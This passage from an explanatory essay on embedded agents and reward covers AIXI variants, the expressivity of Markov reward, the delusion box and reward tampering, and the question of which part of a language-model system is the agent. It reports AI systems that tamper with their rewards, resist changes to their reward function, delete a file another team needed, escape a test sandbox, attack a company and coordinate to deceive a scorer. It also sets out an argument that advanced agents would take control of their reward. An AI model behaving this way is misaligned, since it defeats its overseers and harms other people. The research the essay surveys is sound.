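Now suppose we care only about whether she arrives on time.

| Route | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | late | on time | on time |
| Highway | on time | on time | on time |
| Country road | on time | on time | on time |

Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as the same act and identical columns as the same state. The highway and the country road become one option, and cloud and sun become one state. The matrix shrinks from three by three to two by two, and discovering the country road no longer gives the driver a new action. The number of actions an agent has therefore depends on how finely we describe the world.

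The theory can also describe agents within agents. A sales department is a subagent of a company, and a personal assistant may be a subagent of both. A driver who has promised not to take the highway has fewer options and is a subagent of the driver she was before. Swapping the rows and columns turns the agent into the environment, much as swapping actions and observations does in Abel and colleagues' definitions.

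This gives a precise way to compare boundaries, which AIXI's fixed interface lacks. But every frame still assumes that its agent can freely choose any row. The matrices don't represent how the agent chooses, so they can't represent an anvil interrupting that process. Putting several frames for the same world side by side makes Emmy's problem easier to state, but it doesn't explain how she should reason.

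### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Wyeth and Hutter study perhaps the most direct way to include AIXI's actions in its model of the world. The programs in their "joint AIXI" output the whole history, both actions and percepts, instead of taking actions as input. The agent uses these programs to predict what it would perceive after each possible action. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

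The test is an environment that copies each action back as the next percept. If the agent plays 0, 1, 1, it perceives 0, 1, 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly. Suppose the copying program is ten bits long, so its weight is $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024. The product of the probabilities AIXI assigned to the percepts that occurred can then never fall below 1/1,024, so AIXI can assign the correct percept a probability of one half or less at most ten times.

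Joint AIXI has no such limit, because the same product falls to zero for at least one infinite sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter show this using an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore and colleagues. On such a sequence, joint AIXI's model will repeatedly fail to predict with confidence that the next percept will be a copy of its action, however long the environment has been copying.

When the agent is part of its environment, its actions help determine which programs keep their weight. A program that copies every action but treats the actions as coin flips loses half its weight at each step. Programs that predict the actions better can overtake it, even if they are wrong about the next percept. An adversary could choose actions that exploit this to confuse the learner, though no program could generate such a sequence.

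Normalisation fixes part of the problem. The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of its programs stop printing. Suppose it gives 0.6 to the correct percept and 0.1 to the wrong one, with the other 0.3 going to programs that stop. Normalisation divides both by their total, 0.7, which raises the correct percept's probability to about 0.86. With this correction, the model learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is still open.

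They also describe a version in which a program's weight changes only according to how well it predicts percepts. This version keeps AIXI's limit on mistakes in the copying environment while still allowing programs that generate both actions and percepts.

The negative result shows that joint AIXI, because of how it models its own actions, loses a guarantee that AIXI has for every sequence of actions. It doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail if it chose its own actions, since it might never produce one of the harmful sequences. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

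### Cooperating with a twin

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also predict actions and percepts together, but their hypotheses include the truth about themselves. Each hypothesis is a "universe" $\lambda$, which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. After history $h$ and action $a$, the weight of each universe becomes

$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\, \frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

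where $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes. Universes that expected the action gain weight, so the agent's own choice is evidence about the world it lives in. The agent takes this into account when it compares actions. To make sure that the true universe is on the list, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles or a related device of their own.

An agent's choice is most informative when its environment contains something similar to it. Meulemans and colleagues mention AI systems built from the same base model, and agents that have independently found the same solution to a problem. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one agent, with these payoffs:

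| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **The agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

A decoupled agent treats its twin's choice as independent of its own. If the twin cooperates with probability $x$, cooperating earns an expected $2x$ points and defecting earns $3x + (1 - x) = 1 + 2x$. Defecting always earns one point more, so both twins defect and get 1 point each.

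Now suppose an embedded agent believes with probability 0.6 that the other player is an exact copy, which will do whatever it does. Otherwise the other player cooperates half the time. Its expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6 \qquad \text{defect: } 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$$

so it cooperates. In general it cooperates whenever it thinks a copy is more likely than not, however often an unrelated player would cooperate. If the other player really is a copy, both get 2.

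The agents don't have to start out this confident. Suppose they play repeatedly and care only about the payoff in the current round, so that neither has any reason to fear retaliation. Each begins with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a strategy drawn at random from their prior would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds. After both have defected $k$ times, the probability of a copy is

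$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\, m_k}$$

If $\alpha$ is 10% and $m_k$ starts at 1 and halves each round, this probability rises as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the other player is a copy | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% |

The twins defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth onwards. But if 20% of the random strategies defect forever, $m_k$ never falls below 0.2, the probability of a copy never exceeds 36%, and the twins never cooperate. The outcome therefore depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues argue for a fairly large $\alpha$ because a universe containing two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one containing two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that any prior that favours short descriptions links an agent's policy to its environment in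 some universes.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether cooperating is rational. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the world and recommends the one that would lead the agent to expect the best outcome, while causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. The agent's choice doesn't cause its twin to cooperate, so a causal decision theorist will say that an agent who cooperates gives up a point and gets nothing in return. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it fits current AI models, which learn correlations between events and can't easily tell which ones are causal.

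A defender of the ordinary framework can draw another reply from the same paper. If a decoupled agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions, as in Wyeth and Hutter's test, it will also cooperate with its twin, though it will wrongly think that its action causes the twin's. Meulemans and colleagues also point out that a decoupled agent can always reproduce the behaviour of their optimal agent if it is certain of a single, suitably chosen environment. Such an agent would have no uncertainty to explore, and there would be little reason to choose that environment in advance. Still, as far as the policy is concerned, embedding changes the prior and not the loop between agent and environment.

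Their theory partly addresses the mushroom problem, since a universe can predict that the agent will act differently after eating the mushroom. But their optimal agent ignores predictions of its own actions when it plans, and assumes it will keep choosing the best action. They also describe a version that, like Self-AIXI, looks one step ahead and relies on its self-model after that. In principle, this version could avoid the mushroom because it would expect to choose badly after eating it.

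### Worlds much bigger than the agent

All these AIXI-like agents have unlimited computing power, and most of the guarantees require the truth to be among their hypotheses. Emmy has neither advantage. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton start from her situation. Their big world hypothesis is that in many learning problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't perceive the full state of the world or store the best action for every state, so it has to rely on approximations. They expect this to remain true as computers improve, because the world will also contain more complex machines.

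A small agent may have to keep learning even if the rules of its world never change. Suppose the weather alternates between wet spells, when it rains on 90% of days, and dry spells, when it rains on 10%, and each spell lasts 100 days. An agent that can store only one number forecasts the chance of rain each day. The best fixed forecast is 50%, with a mean squared error of 0.25. If the agent instead moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each day's outcome (100% for rain and 0% for no rain), its error falls to about 0.13. A larger agent could learn the pattern once, then count the days and get an error of 0.09 without further learning. The small agent does best by continually forgetting and relearning. Abel and colleagues' definition of continual reinforcement learning describes this kind of behaviour.

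One can model a small agent by limiting its memory, but this adds an arbitrary limit to the problem. In 2025, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues instead derived the limit from the agent being part of its environment. They represent the agent as a simple machine simulated by a universal computer and treat the rest of the computer as its environment, so the agent is always smaller than the computer it is part of. They prove that this agent is equivalent to one that interacts with a POMDP with infinitely many states, so the standard framework can describe at least this kind of embedding.

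They also propose a goal for such an agent, called interactivity, which measures how well the agent can keep adapting its behaviour by learning to make new predictions. In their experiments, standard deep neural networks struggled to sustain interactivity. Simpler networks, whose layers only add up weighted inputs, sustained more interactivity as they got bigger.

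## Can a goal be given to an agent as a reward signal?

Interactivity is an unusual goal because it depends only on what the agent learns and does. More often, a designer gives an agent its goal by choosing a reward. This can go wrong if no reward expresses what the designer wants, or if the agent finds a way to get the reward without doing what the designer wants.

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a reward covers everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Sutton and colleagues further claimed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its stores and deal with other squirrels. The two claims are separate, since a reward might express a goal perfectly and still be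 too hard to learn from. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out that if Sutton is right, and if intelligence is, as John McCarthy held, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Her reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. The paper proves that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

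Suppose Bob is a museum guide who alternates between two halls and speaks either English or French in each. Alice doesn't mind which language he uses, as long as it is the same in both halls. She needs a reward that gives both consistent policies the highest possible total and gives the mixed policies less. Let $V_{EF}$ be the total for speaking English in the first hall and French in the second. The reward in each hall depends only on the language Bob uses there, so

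$$V_{EE} + V_{FF} = V_{EF} + V_{FE}$$

because each side counts every combination of hall and language once. If both consistent policies earn the maximum $M$, the left side is $2M$. Neither mixed policy can earn more than $M$, so both must earn exactly $M$. Any reward that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, under any Markov reward, each state has its own list of optimal actions, and any policy that always chooses from the current state's list is optimal. A Markov reward therefore can't express "always go in the same direction" or make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

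Alice can solve this in at least two ways. She can add the language Bob used last to the state and give him one point whenever he uses it again. Or she can use two reward numbers instead of one. The first is 1 for English in the first hall or French in the second, and $-1$ otherwise, and the second is always its negative. Over a visit to both halls, the consistent policies total 0 on both numbers, while each mixed policy totals 2 on one and $-2$ on the other. Alice can therefore pick out the consistent policies by requiring that neither total fall below 0. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies rewards with several numbers, which can express strictly more tasks than a single number can.

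The theorem is thus about rewards that depend only on the most recent steps. Abel and colleagues focus on these because they are standard in reinforcement learning, and because a reward that depends on the whole history would be hard to learn from. Tasks that these rewards can't express are fairly common. The researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

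"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives a fast algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known environment or reports that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward working in both. A designer may therefore need to know which environment the agent will be in before choosing a reward that expresses the task.

### Five conditions for the reward hypothesis

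Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of histories, and of gambles that lead to different histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
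- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$, and one could define the reward at each step as the change in utility. That reward might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible by requiring that

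$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

Here $t$ is a single step, $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with $t$ and continues with $h$, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Adding the same step to the start of two histories can shrink the difference between their utilities but can't reverse it.

Alice's goal for the museum guide breaks the fifth axiom because the language Bob speaks in the first hall changes which language is better in the second. If he has just spoken English, English is better than French, but if he has just spoken French, French is better.

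The theorem reduces the reward hypothesis to the question of whether people's goals satisfy the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that we shouldn't assume they do. Their three "dogmas" are focusing on environments rather than agents, treating learning as a search that ends with a solution, and assuming the reward hypothesis. They want to abandon the first two. They say the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, but they ask researchers to recognise its limits and consider other ways of describing goals.

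They doubt completeness because a reward function has to rank happiness against justice, and a walk on the beach against eating breakfast, even though these may have no common measure. They also doubt independence, which conflicts with choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer \$1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. In each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is \$1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain \$1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of \$1 million.

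Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing the goals people express from how they behave when pursuing them. This is a reasonable answer to the Allais paradox, since people who see the inconsistency in their choices might decide that one of them was a mistake. It works less well for the completeness axiom, because someone who can't rank justice against mercy isn't obviously making a mistake. Still, the designer of a self-driving taxi has to trade safety against punctuality somehow, and the taxi's behaviour will imply an exchange rate between them even if the designer refuses to choose one.

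### The delusion box

A reward that expresses the right goal still has to reach the agent through its environment. Legg and Hutter put the reward there so that the agent could not simply award itself the maximum, but an agent can act on its environment, including the parts that produce its percepts.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau placed a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The environment sends a percept $e$, the box applies a function $d$ that the agent has chosen, and the agent receives $d(e)$. A vacuum-cleaning agent could leave its percepts unchanged, or it could program the box to report clean squares and full reward whatever the state of the floor.

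Ring and Orseau considered four agents that, like AIXI, have unlimited computing power. They differ in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | reward | gives itself the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal seeker | percepts that show it has reached a goal | shows itself those percepts |
| Prediction seeker | predicting its next percept correctly | makes its percepts easy to predict |
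| Knowledge seeker | percepts that rule out hypotheses about the world | has no lasting use for it |

The box doesn't fool any of these agents. The reinforcement learner knows that the floor is dirty, but dirt matters to it only when it affects the reward. The knowledge seeker gives up the box because a percept it programmed itself gives it no new information. It is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers would expect, but most people who buy a vacuum cleaner want it to clean floors, not to seek knowledge.

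Ring and Orseau then stored the agent's code in the environment, as they did again in their later work on embedded agents. This meant the code could now be damaged. Because the box guaranteed maximum reward, the reinforcement learner only had to keep its code intact. Under reasonable assumptions, it behaved exactly like an agent whose only task was to survive.

### Reward tampering and causal diagrams

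A designer may be able to remove the incentive to interfere with reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), look for such designs by drawing diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is trying to maximise. Their diagrams show that an agent might change the rule that calculates its reward, or change the information that goes into the rule:

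$$\text{action} \to \text{reward function} \to \text{reward} \qquad\qquad \text{action} \to \text{observation} \to \text{reward}$$

To keep an agent from changing its reward function to get more reward, Everitt and colleagues have it score its plans with its current reward function, even for steps after that function may have changed. Their proposal has two versions, which treat the agent's future behaviour differently.

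For example, suppose a cleaning robot has ten steps left and earns 1 point for each step it spends sweeping. After the first step, its engineers will update the reward function to pay 1 point per step for mopping instead. The robot can sweep and accept the update. Alternatively, it can spend the first step locking the function, or rewriting it to pay 10 points a step for anything and then locking it. Each kind of agent would score these plans as follows:

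| Agent | Accept the update | Lock the function | Rewrite the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | 10 | 9 | **90** |
| Uses its current function and predicts that its later behaviour will change | 1 | **9** | 0 |
| Uses its current function and assumes that it will go on sweeping | **10** | 9 | 9 |

The ordinary reward maximiser rewrites its reward function. The agent in the second row does not, because it would then stop sweeping, but for the same reason it resists its engineers' attempts to change the function. The agent in the third row neither tampers nor resists, but it is wrong about its own future, so it may start plans that it will later abandon.

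To keep an agent from raising its reward by tampering with its observations, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world, given its whole history, rather than on its latest observation. A robot that knew it had covered its own dirt sensor would not conclude that the floor was clean. But the designer has to find the belief "the floor is clean" inside the agent, which is hard if the agent is a neural network. The analysis also depends on the designer drawing every relevant arrow in the causal diagram.

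### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that the problem would be catastrophic in a sufficiently capable agent. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 according to how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: its reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera reads. The hypotheses would predict different rewards if someone held a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

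The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of both.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and probably acts rationally on them, so it will test the hypotheses if this is worthwhile.
3. It probably has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
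4. The test is cheap whichever hypothesis is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. This includes taking lasting control of its reward.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents in any game that it is possible to win. This includes a contest with people who try to stop it.

The test would be worthwhile even if the agent thought the camera hypothesis was unlikely. Suppose the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of only 1%, the box shows 0.6 on average, and 10,000 steps remain. If the card works, the agent can gain an average of 0.4 extra points per step, so the expected gain from the test is about $0.01 \times 0.4 \times 10{,}000 = 40$ points. A test that takes a single step loses at most 1 point.

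Once it controlled the number, the agent would have a reason to protect the camera from every possible threat. It could always reduce the remaining risk slightly by using more energy, which people also need. Cohen and colleagues discuss designs to which the argument might not apply, such as agents that imitate people or that plan only for a short time inside a sealed room.

The third premise matters less than it may appear to, because the camera hypothesis is true and a well-informed agent would believe it from the start. The argument depends much more on the assumption that the agent chooses its actions to maximise future reward. AIXI does this by definition, but a trained agent may not.

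### Turner's reply

Alex Turner attacked this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a common type of reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$R\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

The gradient is the change that would make action $a$ more likely after history $h$, and the reward $R$ determines the size of that change. The policy doesn't have to perceive the reward or represent it. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. In a cleaning robot, that might be an aversion to dirt rather than a desire for reward.

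Training also can't directly strengthen an action the agent never takes. If the chance of tampering is one in a million per episode and training lasts 10,000 episodes, the robot has a 99% chance of never tampering during training. A robot with an aversion to dirt might later understand how to tamper and decide against it, because the floor would stay dirty. Turner compares this to people who know a drug would give them intense pleasure but avoid it because they don't want to become addicted.

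This reply shows only that reward-seeking isn't inevitable. It could still be likely, because an agent that can reason may think of a way to get reward that it has never tried. If thinking about how its work will be scored helps it earn reward during training, training will strengthen that kind of thinking. Turner's argument also counts against the idea that a designer can give an agent a goal just by rewarding it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

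Some recent evidence suggests that training can produce reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader, which scores the model's work, prefers coding style A and OpenAI's leadership prefers style B. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy used style A 70% of the time and the second used it 40% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 30 points.

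The researchers applied this test to OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. Late in the run, the model's honesty in two tests also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The method gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. The gap was 86 points in one model that other researchers had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original.

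This is fairly strong evidence that trained systems can pursue reward, but it comes from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training might also produce motives that resemble reward-seeking but carry different risks, and that these are at least as plausible. How often each motive arises is still unknown and may vary with the model and its training.

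### How often current agents cheat

An agent's cheating doesn't show that it wants reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may have learned a habit of skipping difficult software tests without thinking about how its work is scored. And a reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes good behaviour earns reward. But cheating is easier to measure than motives, and it matters regardless of why the model does it.

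Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 20 models and reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

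| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

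These rates cover more than reward tampering. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, without altering its own reward or percepts. Other organisations also use broad definitions. The UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, includes any action outside the scope of a task or against its rules. NIST, the US standards agency, includes solving a task with information that the test's designers didn't mean the agent to have.

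However, agents can tamper with the reward signal directly. In 2024 Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials. In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

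All such counts depend on someone or something noticing the cheating. The UK AISI uses an AI monitor and treats its figures as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into its tasks so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can detect when an agent uses one.

Penalising an agent for cheating doesn't necessarily remove its incentive to cheat. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose some if an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule brings an extra 2 points, and the monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 10 points, the expected penalty is 1 point, so maximising reward favours breaking the rule, even if the agent understands why the rule exists. A large enough penalty would remove the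 incentive, but only for violations that the monitor has some chance of catching.

How often an agent cheats also depends on what it has seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for their work to be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. A low rate of cheating among agents working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will behave in a team.

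## Which part of a language-model system is the agent?

The agents in Gray Swan's tests, like most of what people now call AI agents, are language models connected to software. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and gives a probability for each token that could come next:

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$$

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model resembles a policy if tokens are treated as actions and the text so far as the history. However, a policy covers only the agent's own actions, while a model trained only to predict internet text predicts actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does. After answering a question, for example, it may also write the person's next question.

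Chat software turns the model into a policy by stopping it at the end of its turn and inserting what the person actually writes. The model still receives its own words and everyone else's as a single sequence. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares this to a psychiatric delusion in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

### Four boundaries around one bug fix

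Suppose an online shop adds sales tax twice, and a developer asks an AI system to fix it. The model writes a request to search the code for "add_tax". The software runs the search and adds the two matching lines to the text the model reads. The model then writes an edit that deletes one of them. The software applies the edit, runs the shop's tests and stops when they pass. At least four things here could be the agent.

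| Agent | Percepts | Actions | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | all the text so far | the next token | the text itself, the software, the shop's code |
| This conversation | the request, search results, test results | replies, search requests, proposed edits | the software, other conversations |
| The character the model portrays | whatever the "assistant" reads | whatever the "assistant" writes in its own turns | everything else the model could write, including the developer's turns |
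| The model and its software | the request, the contents of files, test results | searches and edits that actually run | the developer, the shop's code |

If the model leaves a bracket out of its search request, the software may return an error message and let it try again. When the agent is the conversation, the faulty request is an action and the error message is a percept. They are neither if the agent includes the software, because the exchange then takes place inside the agent.

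The four candidates also differ in what information they retain. The weights serve many conversations at once and don't change during any of them. A conversation retains all of its own text, but includes nothing from earlier conversations unless the software saved a note and loads it.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to the thread of memory in one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. The hardware is an awkward candidate because different machines can handle successive messages in the same conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the question of physical location interesting but unproductive.

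*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) concentrates on the software because the software determines what the model receives at each step. A rule such as "never edit the tests" can't affect the next action if it is in a memory file that the software hasn't loaded. This is right about written instructions, but training can also build a habit into the weights, which the model can then follow without a written instruction.

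### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the most important boundary within the combined system is between a learned model that predicts text and software written by engineers. The software stores memories, grants permissions, runs tools, retries after errors and determines when to stop. The two parts communicate only through text in a fixed format. The paper calls the boundary between them the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division of mind from body. This differs from the boundary around AIXI, which separates an agent from its world.

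Brains are not divided into a predictor and a separate controller. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal breathing and upright, other loops choose among competing actions, and the cerebellum corrects movements as they happen. The cortex adds predictions that influence these older layers without replacing them. On this account, brains evolved to control behaviour, and prediction developed because it improved control. Developers of language-model agents worked in the opposite order, first training a predictor on text and then adding control.

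Separating the model from the software is a drawback when the two need to share something that is hard to put into words. The model in the example might be unsure whether the second tax line is there for foreign orders. This uncertainty can make the software run an extra test only if the model's output expresses it in a form the software recognises, whereas an animal's uncertainty is continuously available to the circuits that control its movements. The advantages are that the model starts with a great deal of human knowledge about fixing bugs, and that engineers can log every request and block the dangerous ones.

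The paper describes three ways to design such systems, which differ in where the control is.

- **Bounded services** leave control with people. The model suggests deleting the line, and the developer decides whether to do it. The danger is that developers stop checking, or that the advice itself steers them badly.
- **Cartesian agents** divide control between the model and the software, as in the example. They are quick to build, but small errors can accumulate over a long task.
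- **Integrated agents** learn most of the control themselves, including what to remember and when to stop. Some robots already go directly from images and instructions to movements. Such agents may cope better with surprises, but they are harder to inspect and restrain.

Cartesian agents are also sensitive to details of the interface. As evidence, the paper cites a 2024 study of how models respond to irrelevant features of a prompt's format, and another, *Lost in the Middle*, of how they use information in long texts. Both studies tested models that are now old, and neither tested agents with tools. The more recent ARC-AGI-3 scores also suggest this sensitivity, since they depend heavily on the software around the model. However, NVIDIA got its large gain from a whole new system, not a small change. Each score measures the model and software together, not the weights alone.

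### Characters and simulators

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed that a language model is a simulator, distinct from any of the characters, or "simulacra", it can produce. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the idea. A chat system's hidden instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such an assistant would. The character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has "no agency of its own".

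In "Role Play with Large Language Models", Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds also argue that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Suppose someone plays twenty questions with a chatbot and asks it to think of an object. The chatbot gives consistent answers and at the end names an object that fits them all. If the person regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it hadn't chosen one at the start. Similarly, the model keeps a range of possible characters open, and each new line of conversation narrows the range.

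Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording its object in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, so they can commit to an object, or to a plan for fixing a bug. The 2023 account also deals mainly with models trained only to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does starts to look moot once the system can send real emails.

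In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to models that have had further training. They propose that this training mostly refines one character, the Assistant. This explains why, in earlier experiments, models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious, so the training is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. The models did not become malicious when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

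Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of a system's agency lies in the character the model plays. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. A model that has learned only when to switch characters falls between these extremes. For example, a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, but switch to Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020, when someone mentions those Olympics. Neither Alice nor Bob would be lying, but the system as a whole would be deceiving people.

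Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which the user was about to flip a coin to choose between asking a harmless question about dice and asking for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads", which meant the dice question, 88% of the time, and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the same model before its further training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The coin flip should be a percept, but the model predicted the outcome that the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the extreme view that the trained model is purely a predictor of text, but they don't think their observations as a whole favour any one account of where the agency lies. The coin-flip result could mean that the model has preferences of its own, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over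 to other characters.

Reinforcement learning can create agents that aren't characters, such as the programs that learned to play superhuman chess and Go without human examples. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant remained just as useful for predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but they think that could change.

### Sutton's objection

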